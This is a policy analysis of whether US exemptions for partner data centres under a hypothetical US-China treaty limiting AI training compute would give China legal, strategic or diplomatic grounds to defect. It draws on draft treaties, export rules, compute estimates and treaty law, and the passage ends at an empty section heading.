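# Whether Allied Exemptions Would Give China Grounds to Defect from AI Limits

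## Exemptions, grounds and defection: what the question means

Most advanced AI development happens in the United States and China, and no treaty limits how large a model either country may train. Researchers have drafted agreements that would set such limits. One worry is that Washington might accept limits together with Beijing and then be lenient toward data centres in the Gulf, Israel or Europe, where it has partners. Partners here are states that Washington favours, whether or not they are treaty allies. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Israel are partners but have no mutual defence treaty with the United States.

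The worry is that a partner would keep computing power that the limits would forbid in China, and Chinese officials would decide that this matters. They would then find a legal right to respond, a strategic reason, or at least an explanation that other governments will accept, and China would stop complying. Any of these steps might not happen. "Exemption", "grounds" and "defection" also each have several meanings, so two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether an exemption gives China grounds to defect.

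### Where the talks stand

The current round of talks began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two governments agreed to discuss AI safety again (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two sides announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. At the time, neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

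Even the announcements differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts together. The White House wrote "SI" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council wrote "AI" and promised it "in" November. These differences are unimportant in themselves, but they appeared in a shared text of only a few sentences, when both governments were trying to look cooperative.

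Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the agenda was for the two countries to share methods for testing models and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the agenda contains no commitment to slow development. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

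Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

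None of this caps training runs or counts chips. The limits on China's computing power are American export controls, which Beijing never accepted. China has nothing to defect from yet, so the question has to be about a hypothetical agreement.

### What an agreement would limit

Most proposals for limiting AI focus on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute suits this purpose better than data or algorithms because frontier models need enormous amounts of it, large data centres are hard to hide, and governments can count and withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy code. The ability to withhold chips also makes compute contested, since some countries already restrict chip exports.

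Developers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which an agreement would forbid or monitor a run.

The hypothetical used here comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task as an extinction risk, and they concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Their draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much compute to train. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need prior written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.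 Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted.

A limit on training runs can't be enforced if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft also forbids unmonitored clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. A single exempt data centre of that size could therefore complete many banned runs in a month.

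An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China. It could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. Other states could join the agreement, and the Council could later admit some of them as members.

The draft's training article allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, which either power could veto, but none for countries. Chip sales would normally go through only if the buyer was a member, though non-members could still rent chips located in member states, under the same monitoring as everyone else. One suggestion is that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and whose status Beijing disputes, could declare itself bound and admit inspectors without signing, much as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Separate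 articles deal with disputes, enforcement and protective action.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) recommends a looser deal, which it sets out as a year-by-year scenario. The United States and China declare their compute, pause new training, and later resume it with their research open to each other's inspection. They then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, describes the other countries in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries follow the rules and receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), membership would eventually extend to every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each member would regulate its own companies,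 and the others would check that it did so.

Plan A also has each side put new data centres in a third country. In a passage that *A Short Summary of AI 2040* reproduces, China's go in Canada and America's go in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side can expect its rival to seize the site, so it destroys its own chips first. China could not easily seize American chips in Abu Dhabi, so those chips would probably survive the end of the agreement.

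Plan A has little procedure for settling disputes. When the scenario's American and Chinese regulators disagree about a risky technique, the two presidents phone each other, bargain and threaten. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements largely to avoid settling things this way. One of the scenario's authors answered that handling cases one by one would still improve on the present, and invited critics to propose something better. In a quarrel over a partner's data centre, China could measure an exemption against the articles of the Scher draft, but under Plan A it would have to argue from a general understanding that both sides move at the same speed.

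### Four kinds of exemption

An allied exemption is any arrangement, written or tolerated, that leaves a partner's compute under looser limits than China's. A hypothetical campus near Abu Dhabi with 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape the limits in four ways.

The agreement might contain a written carve-out that names the Emirates and gives them a higher threshold. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something close to this. The proposed regime would deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation, alongside a frontier training project that the United States and its allies could run themselves. A privilege of this kind is at least visible before signing, so China can refuse to sign if it finds the privilege intolerable. If China signs, it accepts the privilege, and a later complaint about it looks weak.

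The Emirates might instead be a *partner outside the agreement*. They would have made no commitments under it, and the draft's restrictions on chip sales would do little about chips they already own. But Article I of the draft requires every member, including the United States, to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-member states. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is such a project. The United States could therefore be in breach if its officials shielded the campus from Chinese pressure.

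A *tolerated violation* is harder to prove. In this case the Emirates have joined, the campus runs a forbidden training job, and Washington knows and does nothing. The draft makes such a violation too easy to tolerate, because the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site, by consensus. On the face of Article III, Washington could therefore block an inspection of the campus. The draft also protects each power's own intelligence gathering, so Beijing might well know about the violation but be unable to make the Council act.

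Finally, there is *uncounted compute*, meaning chips that an American company operates on partner soil and that count toward nobody's quota. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, warns in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* that American companies could respond to domestic restrictions by building in countries such as the Emirates. Suppose an agreement gave each state a quota for the chips on its territory. An American company's data center in the Emirates would not count against America's quota, and the Emirates might have a generous quota or none. Washington can regulate the company and Abu Dhabi can regulate the site, so each can hold the other responsible. The Scher draft mostly avoids this problem because it has no national quotas and requires monitoring of every large cluster in a member state, whoever owns it. A negotiated treaty might well have quotas, though,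 since governments like to know what share they are getting.

How much leakage an agreement can tolerate depends on its design. Plan A expects inspectors to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips and calculates that a secret Chinese project using the remainder would need more than a decade to become decisive. A partner exemption much larger than that remainder would use up the margin the plan reserves for cheating. The comparison is imperfect because other states could watch an open campus more easily than a hidden one, although watching would not stop a training run.

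### Three senses of "grounds"

"Grounds to defect" can mean three things. China has a *legal right* to defect if the agreement or general treaty law permits it to suspend its obligations or leave. It has a *strategic reason* if continuing to comply would leave it worse off than defecting. It has an *accepted justification* if enough third states, including states aligned with neither Washington nor Beijing, regard its response as fair.

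These come apart easily. Take the Abu Dhabi campus and vary the facts:

- Suppose the treaty lets either power suspend its obligations after any run above the limit in a partner state, and a hospital group at the campus overshoots slightly while training a model to read scans. China has its legal right. It has lost nothing of strategic value, and few governments would think a hospital's mistake worth the end of the agreement.
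- Suppose instead that the treaty overlooks American-run chips abroad. The campus trains nothing forbidden but grows to a million H100-equivalents that could start work on the day the agreement ends. Nobody has broken a rule, and governments that host similar campuses see no scandal. Chinese planners would still have a strategic reason to hedge.
- Suppose, lastly, that China agreed in writing to spare one small Emirati site from inspection, and Washington then refused the same favour to Indonesia and Brazil. China has no legal complaint and faces no danger. Officials in Jakarta and Brasília might nonetheless find its charge of favouritism persuasive, because they share the grievance.

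In practice, a government that has one of the three will act as though it also has the other two. A state with a strategic reason to leave, for example, will look for a legal clause to cite and an audience to convince. Official statements are therefore poor evidence of a government's motive, though good evidence of what it expects others to believe.

### The range of Chinese responses

Defection means ceasing to do what an agreement requires, and much of what China might do about an exemption falls short of that. In rising order of severity:

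1. **Protest.** China complains in public, through diplomats or in the Executive Council, and goes on complying.
2. **Matching exemption.** China claims the same latitude for a partner of its own, perhaps a Chinese-run data centre in Pakistan. If Washington consents, the agreement grows weaker but both sides still comply with it. If Beijing helps itself without consent, it has moved to partial noncompliance.
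3. **Suspended talks or inspections.** Staying away from a dialogue like the present one breaks no limit on compute. Shutting out inspectors whom the treaty obliges China to admit is a breach, so defection begins partway through this step.
4. **Partial noncompliance.** China remains a member but exceeds a threshold, hides a cluster or stops reporting some of its training runs.
5. **Withdrawal.** China gives notice and leaves.

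The order reflects how much of the agreement survives each kind of defection, and China could start with any of them. It is a poor guide to danger, because a withdrawal gives other states warning, while a hidden cluster may give them no time to react.

The Scher draft would also give China a powerful way to respond without breaking any rule. Every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both a Chinese and an American inspector, and either may refuse. China could respond to an exemption in Abu Dhabi by refusing to approve runs in California until the United States gave way. The United States could do the same to runs in Hangzhou, and medium-sized training would probably stop in both countries while the agreement remained in force.

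## How much computing power an exemption would leave outside the limits

The Abu Dhabi campus in these examples is hypothetical, but a larger one is already under construction there. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a campus that would use 5 gigawatts of electricity. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. If an agreement exempted this campus, how much that mattered to China would depend on how many chips the campus holds, what those chips could train, and how China would fare if the agreement collapsed.

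### What partners are building

G42, an AI company with Emirati state backing, is building the campus, so it controls the site. The first large piece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*.

Even the first 200 megawatts are behind schedule. In December 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* reported that target. The first approved chips had arrived by May 2026, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported a planned opening before the end of the year, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described it as expected in 2026.

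The other 4.8 gigawatts are much less certain. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that the Emirates began to replace the single site with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened ones after Iran named the campus as a target. The story came from six people who spoke to Reuters, and The Straits Times carried it as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Electricity is another obstacle, because the full campus could use as much as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Dispersal would also make an exemption harder to accept, because inspectors or satellites can watch one large campus more easily than a dozen fortified buildings.

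According to an estimate in GDN Online in May 2025, the 200-megawatt part opening in 2026 would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, which is 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. A GB300 does roughly two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so the first 200 megawatts would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents and the full 5 gigawatts about 6 million. If the builders used only H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, the total would be nearer 3.5 million, a sensible low estimate.

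Saudi Arabia's main project belongs to Humain, an AI company set up by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund in May 2025. Humain and Nvidia announced plans for up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. Humain planned to open its first sites in Riyadh and Dammam in early 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI later agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. In November 2025 Washington authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At the conversion above, each authorisation covered nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, already close to the capacity of the hypothetical campus.

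Israel is building on a much smaller scale. In October 2025 the cloud company Nebius opened a site in Modi'in with 4,000 Nvidia B200s, equivalent to somewhat under 10,000 H100s. Nvidia planned a larger site at Mevo Carmel, a 30-megawatt research data centre that it would own and use itself. No public figure exists for chips licensed to Israel because Israeli buyers appear not to need licences, as the next part explains.

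The European Union plans to build "gigafactories", public-private data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four of them. It raised the number to as many as five in April, and 76 groups of companies and governments had expressed interest by June. The largest publicly funded machine running in the Union in 2025 was JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

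Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The table compares each plan with that total. It assumes GB300s at 2 kilowatts each, so the figures are rough.

| Plan | Owner and operator | Size | H100-equivalents | Share of early-2026 world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | G42; OpenAI and Oracle operate | 200 MW | 250,000 | 1.7% |
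| Full UAE campus | G42 with American partners | 5 GW | 6 million | 40% |
| Humain with Nvidia | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | 500 MW | 600,000 | 4% |
| Mevo Carmel | Nvidia | 30 MW | 40,000 | 0.3% |
| Five EU gigafactories | Public-private consortia | 500,000 chips | 1.25 million | 8% |

The last column overstates the share of the world's compute these sites would hold when they open, because Epoch also found that the total was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the total would reach roughly 50 million by early 2027. The first Emirati phase would then be about half a percent of it, and the whole campus, in the unlikely event that it existed by then, about 12 percent. But if China and the United States stopped adding chips under an agreement while an exempt partner continued, the partner's share would grow every month, and a site that looks trivial in an open race could become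 one of the few still being built.

### How American rules sort countries

American export rules are the best available guide to which partners Washington might favour. The Biden administration ranked countries most explicitly in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and then eased the requirement by tier. Eighteen favoured allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy more or less freely. China, Russia and other places under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. All other countries were in a middle tier, generally capped at about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, though companies that accepted security conditions could exceed the cap.

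That middle tier included Israel, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, but also NATO members Poland and Portugal, so the ranking did not simply follow alliances. The first phase of Stargate UAE would be five times the general cap.

Industry and American partners protested the rule, and in May 2025, before it had come into operation, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. An older system of country groups remained. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, maintains the groups. Group D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under an arms embargo, including China. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain more trusted countries. After May 2025 the Bureau enforced the licence requirement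 for D:1, D:4 and D:5, but excused any country that also appeared in A:5 or A:6. Companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they were located.

In November 2026 the Bureau replaced most of this guidance with a formal rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It has several parts that bear on exemptions:

- The rule rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster point out that it keeps the American claim to control certain foreign-made chips worldwide when they derive from American technology.
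- It restores the licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the Bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are excused, provided the exporters report the shipments.
- A data centre anywhere needs a licence if it will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another D:5 country.

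The licence for data centres closes a large gap. The Bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau's press release, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the rule. The Treasury secretary has also been describing the agenda for AI talks with Beijing.

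Europe is the simplest case among the partners. Every EU member is in A:5 or A:6, so the rule itself generally lets European buyers get advanced chips without a licence.

Israel is in D:4, which on its own would make a licence necessary. But it is also in A:6, and the restored requirement has traditionally excluded countries on that list. If the restored requirement keeps that exclusion, an Israeli buyer needs no licence. Singapore is also in A:6, but the November rule names it because the Bureau worries about diversion from there, so the two countries now get different treatment.

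Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and in neither of the A groups, so its buyers need licences, like those in many less favoured countries. Any leniency comes from the licences Washington chooses to grant, such as the one for Humain's 35,000 chips, so an outsider reading only the rule would miss it.

In July 2026 the Bureau moved the *Emirates* from D:4 to A:5, which would normally have ended the licence requirement. But the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the requirement for advanced chips and exempts only named recipients: Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. Other Emirati buyers still have to apply. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, and the companies must apply again to keep them unless they have first "become U.S. companies",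 a phrase the rule does not define. Nothing in the November rule's summary withdraws these arrangements.

For the Emirates, then, leniency depends on both the text of a rule and who is on its list. Licences are therefore a poor measure of exempt capacity. Before July 2026, one could have added up the chips that Washington had approved for G42. Now G42 can receive advanced chips without requesting approval, and the public may learn the total only when the company announces it.

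Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) stresses that the whole arrangement is administrative and that Washington can revise it quickly at any time. It also suggests the model could spread, since the rule does not specify whether the Bureau will offer other countries a similar list. Saudi Arabia would be an obvious candidate.

These rules govern who may receive a chip, whereas the draft treaties would govern what anyone may do with it. G42 could receive 100,000 GB300s under the July rule, which puts no ceiling on the size of a training run. China could receive chips too. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Bureau rule from January, opened case-by-case review for chips like Nvidia's H200, with a cap at half the volume sold in the United States. China can call these rules unfair, but it can't accuse Washington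 of breaking a promise, because none of them is an arms-control agreement. An export favour would become an allied exemption only if a later agreement limited compute and didn't apply the limit to the favoured site.

### How long a forbidden run would take

A count of chips means little until it is converted into training runs. The conversion is simple:

time = FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

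Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have commonly used for training. Meta reported utilisation of roughly 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40 percent is a fair assumption. At that rate, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and 100,000 chips, at 4 × 10^19 per second, would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

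DeepSeek-V3's training run provides a test of the formula. DeepSeek trained the model with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. The formula predicts 47 days of training, while DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. An error of that size does not affect the comparison below.

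| H100-equivalents | What it corresponds to | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest unmonitored cluster in the Scher draft | 5 years | 500 years |
| 760 | Level at which renting to a Chinese company needs an American licence | 38 days | 10 years |
| 100,000 | The hypothetical campus | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 250,000 | First phase of Stargate UAE | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 3.5 million | Low estimate for the full 5 gigawatts | 12 minutes | 20 hours |

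The times for 16 and 100,000 chips are about two and a half times longer than those implied by the Scher draft, which put the time for 16 chips at two years. The draft's figures imply about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip. An H100 could reach that speed at about 50 percent utilisation if it used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit. The draft's assumption is the more pessimistic one for an arms controller, since a determined violator would use whatever arithmetic worked.

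The figure of 760 chips comes from the November rule's threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, counted across any data centres that work together as a single system. The November rule is designed to preserve an American lead, and its limit is nearly fifty times looser than the limit on unmonitored clusters in the Scher draft, which is designed to stop everyone. Under the November rule, a company in Hangzhou could rent slightly less than the threshold from one provider and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks, with no American licence.

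The column for 10^26 matters because a real agreement might well set its limit there. California's frontier model law, SB 53, uses the same figure to decide which models it covers. Raising the limit a hundredfold means that reaching it takes a hundred times as long, so fewer exemptions are serious. Even 760 chips are a problem under the stricter limit, but under the looser one a few thousand exempt chips would need years to complete a single forbidden run, and the Modi'in site would need most of a year. The first phase in Abu Dhabi could still complete about thirty such runs a year.

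Short training times, such as 12 minutes on 3.5 million chips, are better read as a measure of total computing capacity than as a realistic schedule. Each training step depends on the last, and past some point extra chips mostly sit idle until others finish. Splitting the campus into separate sites would add slow connections between them. But a site of that size could run hundreds of large experiments at once, all year, while laboratories in California and Hangzhou waited for permission to run one.

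### When an exemption would give China a reason to leave

Suppose that China's leaders can put a value on their position under the agreement. Let B be the value to China when both powers' limits work properly. An exempt capacity E reduces this by some loss, L(E). Let D be the value of China's position if the agreement collapsed. All three use the same scale. China then has a strategic reason to leave only if

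B − L(E) < D

D is the important term. A government that leaves an agreement on AI also frees its rival from the limits. The United States has more and better chips than China, so China would probably start the resulting race behind. That makes D low and gives China a good deal of room to tolerate an exemption it dislikes.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100 and D is 60. If the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi reduce the value of staying by 5, China gets 95 by staying and 60 by leaving. Chinese diplomats could threaten to walk out, but Washington would have little reason to believe them. They would do better to ask for something worth about 5, such as a similar site for a partner of their own, inspectors in Abu Dhabi, or a promise that the campus will stop at 200 megawatts.

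If the full campus ran outside the limits and China's loss was 50, staying would be worth 50 to China, less than the 60 it would get from collapse, so the test would be met. China still might not leave. The United States presumably signed because it too preferred the agreement to a race, and it could shrink the exemption until China's loss fell below 40. The agreement would end if Washington thought Beijing was bluffing, if Washington valued the campus more than the agreement, or if it could not credibly promise to keep the campus small. The last is a real difficulty, judging by American export policy. Washington issued a worldwide rule in January 2025, dropped it in May, rewrote the Emirates' status in July 2026 and changed the system again in November.

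The simple test also treats D as fixed, and it probably isn't. If the agreement collapses after the campus is finished, American companies enter the race with millions of extra chips in a place China can't easily reach. Suppose this lowers D from 60 to 45. Once the campus is running, China gets 50 by staying and 45 by leaving, so it stays, though resentfully. But if Chinese planners foresee this before the campus is built, they can see that leaving now would get them 60 rather than 50, so their best time to leave is before the exemption has done any harm. An announced plan for 5 gigawatts could therefore be a stronger reason to defect than 200 megawatts in operation, and a reliable limit on growth may reassure China more than a reduction in what already exists.

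Secret cheating needs a separate calculation from withdrawal, because the United States would stay bound by the limits until someone found the hidden Chinese cluster. Cheating could therefore look attractive to China even when withdrawal did not, and it may have looked attractive before any exemption. An exemption adds to the temptation only if it makes a hidden cluster more valuable, perhaps as insurance against the Abu Dhabi campus, or makes punishment less likely, because Washington would be embarrassed to punish China for what it permits there. The effect on punishment could be large even when L(E) is small.

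L(E) depends on much more than the number of chips, including who can use them remotely. A laboratory in San Francisco can use a data centre in Abu Dhabi almost as easily as one in Texas. If the agreement allows this, the data centre is in practice American capacity, and Beijing would have good reason to count it that way. But if Chinese companies could also rent a fair share of the exempt chips, under the same monitoring as other users, China would lose much less and might even gain. The November rule currently makes this difficult above about 760 H100s, because renting more would need a licence that Washington could refuse. By protecting the American lead, the rule would increase China's loss from an exemption and so make the exemption more dangerous for the agreement.

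*American operation* also raises the loss. If Emirati engineers ran the campus to train models for hospitals and oil companies in the Gulf, China might dislike it, but the benefit to the United States would be limited. The United States would benefit more from OpenAI and Oracle running the same chips, because they would bring home what they learned. The July rule also presses G42 to become an American company, after which Washington could hardly call the campus a foreign project. One consolation for China is that a government with such a firm hold on the operators can also stop them, so it would be reasonable to ask Washington to count these chips against its own limit.

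A site that only serves finished models to customers, work known as inference, could still do harm. Converge Digest lists inference among the purposes of Stargate UAE, and EconoTimes reports that G42's chief executive sees AI services as a possible export business. But operators can switch many of the same chips to training. Inference also matters for research, since a company could use a large campus to run many copies of a model that writes code and designs experiments. A limit on training runs alone would not restrict this use.

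*Fast AI progress* affects both sides of the test. If better methods tripled the value of each operation every year, 100,000 exempt chips would do the work of 900,000 after two years with no new deliveries. China would also have less time to react. Beijing can watch the campus and complain when something happens if a dangerous lead takes five years to build, but if it takes three months, Chinese planners have to respond to what the campus *could* do, and L(E) rises even if the operators behave perfectly.

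But fast progress also makes collapse worse for China if it is behind, because a small initial lead would grow quickly, and worse for everyone if the systems are hard to control. That lowers D. If D fell by more than L(E) rose, China would have a stronger complaint but a weaker reason to leave. But if Beijing thought that it was about to catch up, or that American companies operating from Abu Dhabi were about to gain an irreversible lead, the same speed would be a reason to leave at once. Chip counts can't show which of these views Chinese leaders would hold.

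## What treaty law would let China do

A government can have a strategic reason to leave an agreement without having a legal right to do so. After an allied exemption, China could seek a legal basis for defecting by alleging a serious breach, arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally, taking countermeasures, or using the agreement's own withdrawal clause. These routes have different conditions and would free China from different obligations. All four assume a binding treaty. Either side could abandon a political understanding without breaking the law of treaties.

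### Where China and the United States stand

Most of the relevant law is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement about how states make, interpret and end treaties. China joined in 1997, according to the status list in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States signed in 1970 but never ratified it, although Richard Nixon urged senators to consent in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). Saudi Arabia is a party, but the United Arab Emirates and Israel do not appear in the Dutch government's list of members, Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*.

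The Convention therefore does not bind the United States as a treaty, but much of it applies as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding. The American ocean agency NOAA, which deals with many treaties, writes that the United States generally recognises the Convention as an authoritative restatement of customary law. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for American judges, quotes the State Department's more guarded view that "many of the provisions" are customary law. American lawyers could use that difference to dispute whether a particular article is customary law. They would have trouble disputing the rule on breach, because the United States relied on it in 2019 to suspend the INF Treaty, a ban on intermediate-range land-based missiles, after accusing Russia of a material breach.

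### Material breach

Article 60 of the Convention (text archived by UNHCR) lets states respond to a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without legal basis or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. The definition does not include the size of the violation. Suppose the Emirates had joined the AI treaty and a hospital group in Abu Dhabi exceeded the training threshold by one percent. On a literal reading, that would be a material breach, because the threshold is essential to the treaty's purpose. Lawyers disagree about this reading, and the American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law counts only "significant" violations.

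If the treaty had only two parties, a material breach by the United States would let China suspend it or end it altogether. A training run in Abu Dhabi would not be enough, since the Emirates would have promised nothing. With more members, Article 60 offers three responses:

- All the other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator or for everyone. If the Emirates were the violator, China would need Washington's vote.
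- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. This is of little use to China, which would still owe the same limits to the United States.
- Any party can suspend its own obligations toward everyone, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party".

Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example of a treaty in which each party's restraint depends on everyone else's, and China would say that an AI limit works the same way. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make this easy to argue. Its preamble describes superintelligence as a threat to all human life, so the United States could hardly call a forbidden training run in Abu Dhabi a local matter. But the preamble would also be awkward for China, because a second forbidden run in Hangzhou would add to the danger that China was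 complaining about.

China could suspend the treaty this way, but the treaty would survive. Article 72 forbids a suspending state from obstructing the treaty's resumption. Chinese companies could probably resume training under this rule, but scattering chips among secret sites would be hard to defend, since inspectors might never find them all again.

Article 65 requires a state to notify the other parties of what it plans to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. In three months, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 310 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, or three of 10^26, so China would surely plead urgency. If another party objects, the states must seek a peaceful settlement.

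Waiting too long is also risky, because under Article 45 a state can lose its right to invoke a breach if it learns the facts and then acts as though nothing were wrong. If Chinese intelligence found a forbidden run and Beijing said nothing for three years while inspections continued, the United States could argue that China had accepted the run. China could protect its claim with an early written protest, which would have little downside.

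China could also act too early, as Hungary did in a dispute over dams on the Danube. In May 1992 Hungary ended its treaty with Czechoslovakia, which was building a canal that would let it divert the river on its own. Czechoslovakia diverted the water that October. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the diversion had broken the treaty but building the canal had not, so Hungary had acted prematurely. By the same reasoning, building a 5-gigawatt campus would not breach a limit on training runs, but starting a forbidden run would. China's strongest strategic reason to leave may come before the campus opens, when China could not yet cite a breach.

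### A fundamental change of circumstances

Article 62 lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, even if no one has done anything wrong. The earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. A state can't rely on a change that its own breach produced.

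Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that AI could meet this test. The likely case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. China could well argue that American and Chinese leadership in AI was an essential basis of its consent.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Washington and Abu Dhabi announced their campus in May 2025, so negotiators of a later treaty could hardly have overlooked it. The Scher draft also has rules for non-members, which is good evidence that its parties would have foreseen trouble from them. Article 62 also requires a change in the extent of what a state must do, and China's obligations would not have grown. Compliance would have become less favorable to China, but its companies would have to stay below the same 10^24 FLOP limit before and after the campus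 opened.

Courts have read the rule narrowly. In the Danube case, Hungary pointed to the fall of communism, new environmental knowledge and the project's poor economics, and the court still rejected the argument. Argentina rejected the rule itself when it ratified the Convention, and Chile declared that the main paragraphs would not apply to it. China would have a better case after a real technical surprise, such as a method that let a few hundred chips do the work of 100,000, than after the growth of a publicly known campus.

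### Countermeasures

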